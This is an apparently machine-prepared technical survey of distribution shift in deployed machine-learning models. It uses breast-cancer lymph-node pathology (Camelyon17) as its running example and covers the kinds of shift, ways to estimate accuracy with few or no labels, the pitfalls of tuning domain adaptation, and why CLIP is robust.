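# Making deployed models robust to distribution shift: diverse training data and scale compared with invariance objectives

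## The problem and the available remedies

A machine-learning model is trained on one body of data and then used on another. A carmaker trains a driving system on the roads of some cities and sells the car in others; a retailer fits a model to last year's customers and applies it to this year's. Distribution shift is any difference between the two bodies of data. It can reduce a model's accuracy, sometimes steeply, without causing a software error. Engineers can respond by training on broader data, collecting what is missing, and arranging for people to handle the cases the model is likely to get wrong. Or they can change the training objective so that the model's predictions don't depend on whatever differs from one setting to the next.

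Detecting the spread of breast cancer illustrates the problem. To learn whether a cancer has begun to spread, a surgeon removes the lymph node it would most likely reach first, and a pathologist searches thin stained sections of the node for tumor cells. The work is tedious, and small metastases are easy to miss. In *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) described CAMELYON, a set of scanned slides from five Dutch medical centers that they had released so that others could train automatic detectors. (H&E stands for hematoxylin and eosin, the two dyes.) In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used 50 of the slides, ten from each center, to test whether a detector works at a hospital absent from its training data.

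Their version, Camelyon17-WILDS (Camelyon17 from here on), has about 450,000 square patches cut from the slides. Each patch is 96 pixels wide, roughly a tenth of a millimeter of tissue, and the task is to predict whether its central 32-by-32 region contains any tumor. Three hospitals supply 302,436 patches for training, a fourth supplies 34,904 for tuning, and a fifth supplies 85,054 for the final test. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive.

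A domain is a group of data with a common origin, here one hospital. The source is the labeled data on which the model trains, so the three training hospitals are source domains. The target is the data the model receives in deployment, here from the fifth hospital. The hospitals differ in their patients and in how they stain and scan tissue. CAMELYON's slides came from scanners made by three manufacturers. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that staining is the main source of variation.

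The usual way to check a model is to train it on part of the labeled data and measure its accuracy on the rest, which is set aside at random. In Camelyon17 the held-out part is 33,560 patches from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so both sets share patients, stain and scanner. Some held-out patches can even share pixels with training patches, since neighboring patches overlap by two-thirds of their width. High accuracy on the held-out patches is good evidence of accuracy on further patches from those 30 slides, but rather weak evidence of accuracy on anything else. Suppose one detector has learned the shape of tumor nuclei, and another has learned a shade of purple that happened to accompany tumor in three laboratories. Both score well on held-out patches from those laboratories, but only the detector that relies on nuclei stays accurate at a new one. Koh and colleagues found a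 similar problem. Some of their trained models did well at both old and new hospitals, but they could not reliably identify those models from the training and validation data.

### Three kinds of shift

Here x is an input (a patch) and y is its label (tumor or normal). Their joint distribution can be factored in two ways. The first, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), multiplies how often each kind of image occurs by the chance that such an image shows tumor. The second, p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y), combines how common tumor is with the range of appearances of tumor and normal tissue. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

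Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays fixed. For example, a new hospital's slides may be pinker or its patients older, but any given image would get the same diagnosis there as at the source hospitals. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call the first case acquisition shift and the second population shift. If the source hospitals also saw some older patients, a good model carries over to a hospital that sees more of them. A new scanner, however, may produce images unlike any in the source data, so the model has to extrapolate.

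Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays fixed. For example, tumors may look the same but be more or less common. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 27 of 103 cases from Emory University were malignant, compared with 36 of 78 in the test set from Duke and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. (The patients also differed in age, so this was not label shift alone.) Suppose a detector trained on data in which half the patches contain tumor gives a patch a 90 percent chance of tumor, or odds of 9 to 1. At a hospital where 5 percent of patches contain tumor, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 5/95, so the right probability for an identical patch is about 32 percent. A team that knows the new frequency can make this correction directly, but one that doesn't will raise many false alarms. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between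 sites* calls disease prevalence the most obvious difference between clinical sites, and one that particularly affects calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so the same image gets a different label. Pathologists distinguish metastases from isolated tumor cells, which are single cells or clusters no larger than 0.2 millimeters. The staging rules that Litjens and colleagues reproduce put a patient with only isolated cells in a subclass of stage N0, the stage for cancer that has not reached the nodes. Camelyon17 labels a patch as tumor if any pixel in its center is tumor, but a hospital that wanted alerts only for metastases would label some of those patches negative. Castro and colleagues give more ordinary causes, such as centers with slightly different grading scales, or senior radiologists labeling at one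 site and trainees at another. They see no clean statistical fix, and someone may have to reconcile the labels by hand or annotate part of the data again.

Camelyon17 contains mostly covariate shift because of how it was constructed. Koh and colleagues kept equal numbers of tumor and normal patches from every hospital, which removes label shift, although in the clinic the vast majority of these lymph nodes are free of metastases. One group of annotators outlined the tumors from all five centers, using a second stain that makes tumor cells easy to see, which leaves little room for concept shift. Good accuracy on this benchmark is therefore evidence that a model can handle new stains and scanners, but not that it can handle the change in tumor frequency that any real deployment would bring immediately.

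Outside benchmarks, different kinds of shift usually occur together. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate-cancer model trained on high-resolution scans of mostly younger patients and then deployed on ordinary scanners in an older population. The images' appearance and the patient population both change, and the model may have learned to treat image quality as a predictor of cancer. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from online retail, in which a model predicted which customers would stop buying. After the period covered by the training data, the company launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion. The promotion drew a different mix of customers (covariate shift), and large discounts sent by email, which had been associated with customers leaving, became associated with their staying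 (concept shift).

### Why no method handles every shift

Suppose that every source patch is bluish and every patch at the new hospital is pinkish, some dense with nuclei and some sparse. Here are two hospitals that the new one might be:

- Target A: dense pink patches are tumor, sparse pink patches are normal.
- Target B: dense pink patches are normal, sparse pink patches are tumor.

The labeled source data and the unlabeled pink images are the same in both cases, so a learning algorithm given only these data must produce the same detector whichever hospital is the real one. The detector gets a patch wrong under B whenever it gets that patch right under A, and vice versa, so its two error rates sum to 1 and at least one of them is 50 percent or more. Using more unlabeled images or a better algorithm does not change this.

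Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general form of this. They place inputs along a line at tiny regular intervals and assign the odd-numbered points to the source and the even-numbered points to the target. Any stretch of the line then holds nearly the same share of each, so the unlabeled data look almost identical by their distance measure, without a difference as visible as color. Covariate shift also holds, because the source and target have no points in common and so cannot disagree about any point's label. The target's labels can still be the opposite of the source's. They show that learning can succeed if the inputs are similar and some single classifier, of the type the learner is considering, has low error on both source and target. Verifying that second condition requires labels from the target.

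Any pathologist would call Target B absurd, knowing that dye does not decide malignancy, but that knowledge is in neither dataset and has to be added as an assumption. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* proves that even when the labeling rule is known to be the same in both places, success cannot be guaranteed without either strong prior knowledge about the task or prohibitively large training samples. Castro and colleagues call any learning from the training set "arguably pointless" when nothing is known about the shift. Every remedy below relies on an assumption about how the target may differ, so a team choosing between them has to decide which assumption it can defend.

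### Ordinary training and the settings beyond it

Ordinary training goes by the name empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It pools the labeled patches from all three source hospitals and looks for the model f that minimizes the average loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n is the number of patches and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the prediction on patch i is. Which hospital a patch came from plays no part. A hospital that contributes more patches has more influence, and any pattern that lowers the average is fair game, including the shade of purple. The case for ERM is that the average over a large sample approximates the expected loss on new data from the same distribution. Duan and colleagues point out that random splits and cross-validation rest on that same premise, so the standard way of evaluating a model cannot expose the standard way of training it.

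Alternatives to ERM differ first in the data they require. Domain generalization uses labeled data from several source domains and no data from the target, as in the basic Camelyon17 setup. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) note in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that, because the target is unseen, such methods must assume that some statistical regularity holds across the training and test domains; the methods differ in which regularity they assume.

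Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) adds unlabeled data from the target domain before deployment, which is often realistic. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) observe that labeling slides takes painstaking work by expert pathologists, but hospitals accumulate unlabeled slides during normal operation. Their extension of Camelyon17 supplies 600,030 unlabeled patches from the target hospital.

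Test-time adaptation updates a trained model during deployment, using the unlabeled cases as they come in. A well-known example is *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020). For each incoming batch, Tent recomputes the means and variances that the network uses to normalize its internal features. It then adjusts the scale and offset of those normalized features, which make up under 1 percent of the model's parameters, to make the predictions more confident. By default, the adjustment takes effect from the next batch. Tent is attractive because it needs no source data or labels, but this also makes it risky, because it has to use confidence as a stand-in for correctness. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that methods which adapt without source data, or continually on a stream, have a higher risk of drift.

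UDA and test-time adaptation overlap slightly. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, also count as test-time adaptation any method that trains on the whole unlabeled target dataset for several passes before predicting, provided it works from the trained model alone. Their criterion is whether the method needs the source data, which matters in practice because a hospital may be allowed to share a model but not the slides used to train it.

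### The remedies

Broad pretraining means starting with a foundation model, which has already been trained on large and varied data, and fine-tuning it on the labeled source patches. The pretraining data may cover enough variation that images from the new hospital are less unlike those the model was trained on. Targeted collection means identifying conditions missing from the source data, such as a scanner or a staining protocol, and getting labeled examples of them.

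Invariance objectives add a penalty to the training loss when the model depends on the domain or another named factor. Among the best known are DANN and CORAL, which make the feature distributions of different domains more similar, and IRM, which seeks features on which the same classifier is optimal in every domain. The literature calls matching feature distributions "alignment", a sense unrelated to giving an AI system human values. Adaptation to unlabeled data covers unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) and test-time adaptation. It may align source and target features or use self-training, in which the model learns from its own predictions on the new images.

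Abstention lets the detector pass doubtful patches to a pathologist. Monitoring means watching the deployed system for signs that its error has risen. Routine records may not be enough for monitoring. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* argues that deployed systems seldom come with checks on image quality or on patients' other illnesses, so a shift in either can go unnoticed unless someone tests the images themselves.

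Concept shift is the hard case for nearly all of these remedies. If the new hospital labels its data by a different rule, only labels from that hospital can reveal the difference, and most of the remedies don't use them.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Broad pretraining | A suitable pretrained model; labeled source data | A different labeling rule at the target; variation missing from both pretraining and fine-tuning data |
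| Targeted collection | Access to the missing conditions; money and expert time for labels | Conditions nobody thought to sample; changes after collection ends |
| Invariance objectives | Labeled data from several domains, or a known factor to ignore; for some methods, unlabeled target data | A different labeling rule; a changed class frequency |
| Adaptation to unlabeled data | Unlabeled target data, before or during deployment | A different labeling rule; a changed class frequency can turn it harmful |
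| Abstention | A usable confidence score; a person or fallback to take the case | Confident errors; a target so different that the model should abstain on most cases |
| Monitoring | A record of inputs and predictions; some target labels to confirm harm | The fault itself, and errors made before the alarm |

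## Measuring accuracy on deployment data with few labels or none

### Testing on whole domains

A team with data from several hospitals can estimate a detector's accuracy at a new hospital before it has any data from there. The team trains the detector on all the hospitals but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each hospital has been left out once. A random split tests the detector only on hospitals that were also in the training data, so it doesn't reveal any difference in accuracy between those hospitals and a new one.

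The gap between source and deployment accuracy can be large. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) evaluated at least 150 trained models on Camelyon17, at the source hospitals and at a new one. The fitted line predicts about 75 percent accuracy at the new hospital for a model with 95 percent at the source hospitals, and about 70 percent for a model with 90. It predicts individual models poorly, because source accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in target accuracy. On satellite images from WILDS, source accuracy explained more than 99 percent. A random split can therefore rank models almost perfectly on one task and very badly on another, and a team needs data from separate domains to find out how well it ranks models on their task.

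The held-out group should differ from the training data in the way that deployment will. A team worried about new scanners should hold out scanners, and a retailer worried about next year should hold out the latest months. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, used 88 brain scans from one scanner for training and validation, and 565 from 12 other scanners for testing. For skin lesions, they trained on one collection and tested on seven from other institutions. Teams should tune settings on a separate domain, such as the fourth hospital in Camelyon17, because a test hospital used to choose settings no longer represents an unseen one.

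The number of domains limits the precision of this test, however many patches each one contains. Suppose five held-out hospitals give accuracies of 94, 91, 88, 85 and 72 percent. The mean is 86 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the average across hospitals is about ±11 points. Accuracy at the next hospital could easily be as low as 72 percent, so the lowest figure deserves as much attention as the mean.

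### Labeling a small target sample

Once the target hospital is known, the most direct evidence is a random sample of its own cases, labeled by an expert. For an accuracy p measured on n independent cases, the usual 95 percent interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 90 percent accuracy, 200 labels give a confidence interval of about ±4.2 points. That is enough to detect a drop to 75 percent, but not to distinguish 90 percent from 88. Halving the interval takes four times as many labels, so ±2 points requires about 860 and ±1 point about 3,460.

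Those figures assume independent cases, but patches from the same slide are not independent. If the 200 patches come from ten slides, 20 from each, and errors on the same slide have a correlation of 0.1, the sample gives about as much information as 69 independent patches, and the interval widens to about ±7 points. It is therefore much better to spread the labels across many patients than to concentrate them on a few.

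Accuracy on rare classes is harder to measure. If 5 percent of patches contain tumor, 200 random patches include about ten tumor patches, too few to measure sensitivity, the share of tumor patches that the detector flags. Measuring a sensitivity of 90 percent to within ±5 points takes about 140 tumor patches, or nearly 2,800 random ones. A team can reduce the work by labeling a larger share of the patches that the detector flags, then weighting each label to correct for the uneven sampling. It still has to label some unflagged patches, because those include all the tumors the detector missed.

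Unlabeled cases can narrow the interval further. Prediction-powered inference starts from a model's predictions on a large unlabeled set, then uses the labeled cases to correct their average error. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to true and false positive rates, and to settings with covariate shift. How much the interval narrows depends on the quality of the predictions.

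### Finding out why accuracy fell

A labeled sample can show that accuracy fell from 95 to 80 percent, but not how much of the drop came from unfamiliar inputs and how much from familiar inputs that now have different labels. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a way to divide the drop between these causes. The method needs enough target labels to evaluate a model, which is fewer than training one would take.

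Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of inputs in the source and the target. Nobody can compare how source and target label an input that occurs in only one of them, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution that favors inputs common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

To approximate it, they train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, every source case gets a weight equal to its predicted probability of being a target case, and every target case gets the reverse. The weighted averages give the model's error on shared inputs, once with source labels and once with target labels. Suppose these are the results:

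- Error on all source cases: 5 percent.
- Error on shared inputs, with source labels: 8 percent.
- Error on shared inputs, with target labels: 9 percent.
- Error on all target cases: 20 percent.

Error rises by 15 points in total. Three points come from a larger share of cases that were already hard in the source data, one from a change in how inputs relate to labels, and 11 from inputs that are rare or absent in the source data. This team should collect more of those unfamiliar inputs.

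Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, using a model that predicts whether a person has a job. In one case, they left education out of the inputs and trained the model on data from West Virginia. Its accuracy was 70 percent there and 61 percent in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 percent. In another case, the training data covered only people aged 25 or under. The method attributed the drop to unfamiliar inputs, and adding data from all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66 to 73 percent. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young ones, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69 to 80 percent.

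Each fix would have done little for the other problems. Neither reweighting West Virginia's records nor adding unlabeled data from Maryland could have supplied the missing education column. Cai and colleagues built these shifts, so they knew the right answers in advance. A team with a naturally occurring shift has no known answers to check against, but it can try the suggested fix and measure again.

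Shifts in images are harder to diagnose because the source and target may share no inputs to compare. If every target patch is pink and every source patch bluish, for example, the second classifier separates them perfectly. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the features in a network's last hidden layer. An apparent change in labeling may then mean only that the network discarded information needed for the target. They found this pattern on satellite images with DANN, the feature-alignment method. DANN reduced the loss due to unfamiliar features but made the relation between features and labels less stable, and its accuracy on the target was no better than with ordinary training.

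An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the model has become much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for such groups by extending the split between changed inputs and changed outcomes. A domain expert first sets the smallest group size and the smallest change worth reporting.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels may take weeks to arrive, and a company may have hundreds of sites. Several methods estimate accuracy from unlabeled target cases alone, but all of them depend on an assumption about the shift.

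A detector labels dark patches tumor and light patches normal. In the source data, half the patches are tumor, and 90 percent of tumor patches and 30 percent of normal patches are dark. Accuracy is therefore 80 percent, and 60 percent of all patches are dark. At a new hospital, only 36 percent are dark. Two kinds of shift could produce the same unlabeled patches but different accuracies. If dark and light patches are each as likely to be tumor as before (covariate shift), accuracy is 83 percent. If tumor and normal patches are each as likely to be dark as before but tumor patches have become rarer (label shift), accuracy is 72 percent.

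Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without further assumptions, target accuracy can be determined only if the source data and the unlabeled target inputs fix how the target's labels depend on its inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a simple example in which the inputs stay the same but random errors enter the labels. Accuracy against those labels falls, but any estimate based on inputs alone does not change.

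The simplest estimate of a model's accuracy is its average confidence. If the model gives its chosen labels an average probability of 92 percent, its estimated accuracy is 92 percent. This works only if confidence matches accuracy on the deployment data, and *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that many calibration methods do not reliably preserve that match under shift.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, or ATC, which requires less of the confidence scores:

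1. Take labeled source cases that the model did not train on, and measure its error on them, say 10 percent.
2. Find the confidence level that exactly 10 percent of those cases fall below, say 0.80.
3. Count the target cases below 0.80. If 23 percent are, the estimated accuracy is 77 percent.

ATC only assumes that the share of cases below the threshold stays equal to the share the model gets wrong when the data shift; the cases themselves need not be the same. On most of the benchmarks that Garg and colleagues tried, its average error was below 6 points, much lower than that of earlier methods. The average error was between 7 and 18 points, depending on the dataset, when the target contained new kinds of object within the familiar classes, such as animals of a kind absent from training. On Camelyon17, Baek and colleagues measured an average error of 11.9 points for ATC.

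With imbalanced classes, models also tend to be too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones, so a single threshold fits neither. Li and colleagues set a threshold for each predicted class, which cut ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points across 197 shifts in three classification tasks. Applying the same idea to several confidence methods reduced the average error in estimating sensitivity from 20 to 15 points, which is still too large to support a decision to deploy a cancer detector.

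*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates performance by comparing the detector's outputs with the class frequencies in its training data. Its estimates were less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted labels, and most were off by less than 10 points. The method presumably becomes less accurate when the true class frequencies change, because it relies on those from training.

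**Agreement between models.** Baek and colleagues noticed a regularity across many neural networks. On some shifts, target accuracy follows source accuracy along a straight line, once both are on the probit scale (the inverse of the normal distribution function). On those same shifts, the rate at which two networks agree with each other follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so a team can find the line from agreement and then use it for accuracy:

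1. Train several networks, or save one network at several points in its training.
2. For every pair, measure how often they agree on held-out source cases and on unlabeled target cases.
3. Fit a line to these pairs of values on the probit scale.
4. If the points lie close to the line, apply its slope and intercept to each network's source accuracy.

On the satellite images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. For a network with 60 percent source accuracy, it gives an estimated target accuracy of about 55 percent, while the line fitted to the true accuracies gives 53 percent.

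Unlike ATC, this method lets a team check without labels whether its estimates are likely to be accurate, by seeing whether the agreement points form a line. On eight shifts where they did, a refined version called ALine-D had average errors between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points. On Camelyon17 the agreement points scattered widely and, as the scatter suggested, the estimates were worse. Their average error was 5.5 percentage points, still less than half of ATC's. The matching lines appeared only for neural networks, so a team that uses random forests cannot rely on them.

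Even a good line does not rule out a changed labeling rule. In the earlier example of Targets A and B, where the same pink patches have opposite labels, the networks' agreement is identical at both hospitals. The check relies on past experience that accuracy follows a line when agreement does.

**Bounds from disagreement.** ATC and ALine-D give a best guess. For a safety decision, a figure that accuracy is unlikely to fall below may be more useful. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, built such a bound, called Dis², by searching for a plausible way in which the detector could be wrong:

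1. Keep the detector fixed and train a second classifier, the critic, on its features or its raw class scores. Reward the critic for agreeing with the detector on source cases and disagreeing on target cases.
2. On fresh data, subtract their rate of disagreement on the source from the rate on the target.
3. Add the difference to the detector's source error, plus an allowance for sampling.

Suppose the detector's source error is 5 percent, and the critic disagrees with it on 3 percent of source cases and 25 percent of target cases. Adding the 22-point increase in disagreement to the source error gives 27 percent. With 5,000 cases from each side and a 1 percent chance that the bound fails, the sampling allowance adds 4.8 points, which brings the bound on target error to 31.8 percent. The detector's accuracy on target cases should then be at least 68 percent.

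The critic's labels stand in for the unknown true labels. The bound holds if the true labels are no worse for the detector than the critic's, but Rosenfeld and Garg search only among simple, linear critics. This condition can fail on target B, where a detector that relies on the density of nuclei gets every patch wrong. A linear critic that uses only color and density can label all pink patches normal, but it cannot reverse the meaning of density for pink patches alone. If half the patches are dense, the bound on error is only about 50 percent, while the true error is 100 percent. Rosenfeld and Garg consider such reversals unlikely in practice, and their results on 11 image datasets support this view. The bound computed from class scores held in 99 percent of cases for models trained without domain-adversarial methods.

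The main exception is DANN and a related method, for which the bound held in only 75 percent of cases. This is predictable, because feature alignment, as in DANN, removes the differences between source and target data that would allow a critic to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it on target data.

Dis²'s estimates are also pessimistic, partly because source and target overlap. When a target patch looks just like a source patch, the critic is trained to agree with the detector on the source patch and disagree on the target patch. *ODD* (overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy; Mishra and Liu, 2025) removes this conflict by training a classifier to tell source from target. It multiplies the reward for disagreeing on each target case by the predicted probability that the case comes from the target, so target cases that look like source cases count for little.

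This also requires assuming that, in the overlap, the detector does no worse on the target than on the source. That assumption would fail at a hospital that stopped counting isolated tumor cells as positive, because those patches would look like source patches but have different labels. ODD can also be too optimistic if its classifier overestimates the overlap, which is a particular risk with domain-adversarial features.

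Mishra and Liu compared the methods on the same collection of shifts. An estimate is called safe here if it did not exceed the true accuracy. The two bounds use the detector's class scores.

| Method | Average error, ordinary features | Safe estimates, ordinary features | Safe estimates, domain-adversarial features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% | 3% |
| ATC | 6.6 points | 29% | 20% |
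| Dis² | 15.3 points | 99% | 75% |
| ODD | 11.9 points | 93% | 73% |

ATC's estimates are the closest on average, but they are too high about 70 percent of the time, and Rosenfeld and Garg found that these overestimates grow as true accuracy falls. ODD gives a tighter bound than Dis², but its bound fails on about one shift in 15, compared with one in 90 for Dis². Dis² seems the better choice of the two where errors can hurt people.

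None of these figures can replace a labeled sample. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for prediction sets, which list several possible labels for a case: a label-free method may be justified if someone has verified what kind of shift occurred, and otherwise a labeled audit has to supply the missing information. Label-free estimates are useful for deciding which of many sites to audit first. A low estimate is a good reason to send an expert there, but a high one is weak grounds for skipping the audit. (Testing that continues after launch raises further problems, which belong with monitoring.)

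### Tuning unsupervised adaptation

The lack of labels also makes unsupervised domain adaptation hard to tune. A team has to choose a method, the strength of its penalty, the learning rate and when to stop. In ordinary training, it would pick the settings with the best held-out accuracy. But adaptation aims for accuracy on the target data, where the settings that do best on the source data may do poorly. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) identifies two open choices: which data to validate on, and how to score a model if those data are unlabeled.

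Researchers have proposed many substitutes for accuracy on labeled target data. Importance weighting measures accuracy on labeled source cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the target. Prediction entropy favors models that are confident on the target, although a model that confidently puts every case in one class would get a perfect score. Circular validation adapts a model from source to target and uses it to label the target cases. It then adapts back to the source using those labels and checks how many of the true source labels the resulting model recovers.

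Researchers have often avoided this problem. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues found in *SKADA-Bench* (2024) that many papers on adaptation methods do not validate their settings properly, which inflates the reported gains. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) calls selection by true target labels an "oracle" and notes that adaptation using such labels is no longer unsupervised.

SKADA-Bench measures how much of the gains remain when settings are chosen realistically, without target labels. It tests 20 "shallow" methods, which mostly work on fixed features instead of training a deep network, on four simulated datasets and eight real ones. The real datasets include images, text, tables and brain signals, and make up 51 pairs of source and target. Lalou and colleagues used two nested loops, with the outer loop setting aside test data from both domains. In the inner loop, they trained each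 method on labeled source data and unlabeled target data, and chose its settings using a substitute score. They used target labels only afterward, to measure accuracy on the test data. For comparison, they repeated the selection with true target labels.

The table gives the correlation between each score and target accuracy.

| Score used to choose settings | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
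| True target labels | 0.98 |
| Circular validation | 0.71 |
| Importance weighting | 0.56 |
| MixVal (consistency on blended target cases) | 0.34 |
| Prediction entropy, DEV, soft neighborhood density | 0.06 or less |

Even the best substitutes are imprecise. When circular validation or importance weighting gives a near-perfect score, accuracy could be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent. The bottom row includes two scores that had done well in the papers that introduced them. *Tune it the Right Way* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced soft neighborhood density, which checks whether similar target cases form tight groups, and presented it as more effective than its competitors. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced DEV, a form of importance weighting on learned features, as an unbiased estimate of target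 error. DEV was designed for deep networks, so a test on shallow methods may be unfair to it.

Realistic selection lowered some methods' accuracy by up to 10 percent compared with selection by target labels. On the real datasets, seven of the 20 methods had a worse average rank than a model trained on the source with no adaptation. One of them, transfer component analysis, reduced accuracy on a set of office photographs from 65 to 4 percent. LinOT, a simple linear mapping, ranked best. It averaged 71 percent accuracy across the eight datasets, compared with 65 percent without adaptation and 87 percent for training on labeled target data. Almost half of its gain over no adaptation came from one text dataset, where accuracy rose from 59 to 82 percent.

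Even these results probably overstate somewhat how well the methods would work in practice. Lalou and colleagues gave each method the substitute score that worked best for it on average across the real datasets. Identifying that score required target labels, so a team with a new problem would have to guess which one to use. They also ran a smaller test of deep methods, which left out circular validation because it would have required training each network twice. DANN improved accuracy on all three image datasets but reduced it from 54 to 41 percent on brain signals. They suggest that the difficulty of tuning and the risk of doing worse than with no adaptation may explain why few practitioners use these methods.

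A modest number of target labels removes much of the difficulty. *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods* (2022) includes a selection strategy that uses 100 random labeled target cases. It argues that a company is unlikely to deploy a model without estimating its performance, which requires target labels anyway. The cases used to choose settings should not also be used to measure final accuracy. If 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 90 percent and their measured accuracies vary independently, the best of them will score about 96 percent on 100 cases. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because real settings make many of the same errors. Those 100 labels could also be used for training, so a fair test of unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) would compare it with a model fine-tuned on them.

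## Choosing and fine-tuning a pretrained model

Most teams fine-tune a foundation model on their own labeled source data rather than train an image model from scratch. The choice of model and the fine-tuning method can each change target accuracy by ten points or more, and neither requires training on target data. Teams should therefore choose both before considering an invariance objective or adaptation.

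Much of the evidence concerns CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector. Training brings the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a photograph, a user encodes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption vector is most similar to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP has had no labeled examples of the task.

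### Effective robustness

A model that is better at recognizing objects in general is usually better at recognizing them after a shift too. Effective robustness separates this general improvement from a special ability to cope with the shift. Researchers take many ordinary models trained on the source data and fit a curve β that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy. The effective robustness of a new model f is then

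ρ(f) = (target accuracy of f) − β(source accuracy of f).

For example, let the source be ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and let the target be ImageNetV2, a newer test set that researchers collected in nearly the same way. According to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. For a CLIP model with 75 percent accuracy on ImageNet:

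- Predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2: 75 − 12 = 63 percent.
- Actual accuracy on ImageNetV2: 75 − 6 = 69 percent.
- Effective robustness: 69 − 63 = 6 points.

Suppose an ordinary model gets 85 percent on ImageNet and 74 percent on ImageNetV2, as the curve predicts. Its effective robustness is zero, but a team should prefer it to the CLIP model because it is 5 points more accurate on the target. Effective robustness helps explain what a change in training did, but teams should choose which model to deploy by its target accuracy.

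### What made CLIP robust

Before CLIP, almost nothing produced much effective robustness on the variants of ImageNet. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that the main exceptions among accurate models had trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet set, though some models trained on more data showed no benefit. CLIP then did much better on several shifts at once, but it differed from earlier models in so many ways that the reason was unclear. Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss that matches images with captions.

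They ruled out dataset size by citing earlier experiments in which training on random subsets of the same data lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

To test how captions affect robustness, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained one model on the captions and another on the class labels of the same images. Both models showed roughly the same relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

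The reverse experiment kept a varied set of images, the roughly 15 million captioned Flickr images in YFCC-15M, but removed nearly all the language. An image encoder was trained on the images alone, then fine-tuned on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model reached 35.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9 and 19.9 percent, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

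Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP owed its robustness to a more diverse training distribution. Changing the training images from ImageNet to YFCC raised effective robustness. Prompts and the contrastive loss did not explain CLIP's gains. More than a hundred prompting variants gave no more effective robustness than mixing in random guesses, and contrastive methods trained on ImageNet gave little or none. These experiments strongly support the view that the training distribution matters, but they do not separate the effect of diversity from that of the distribution's other properties.

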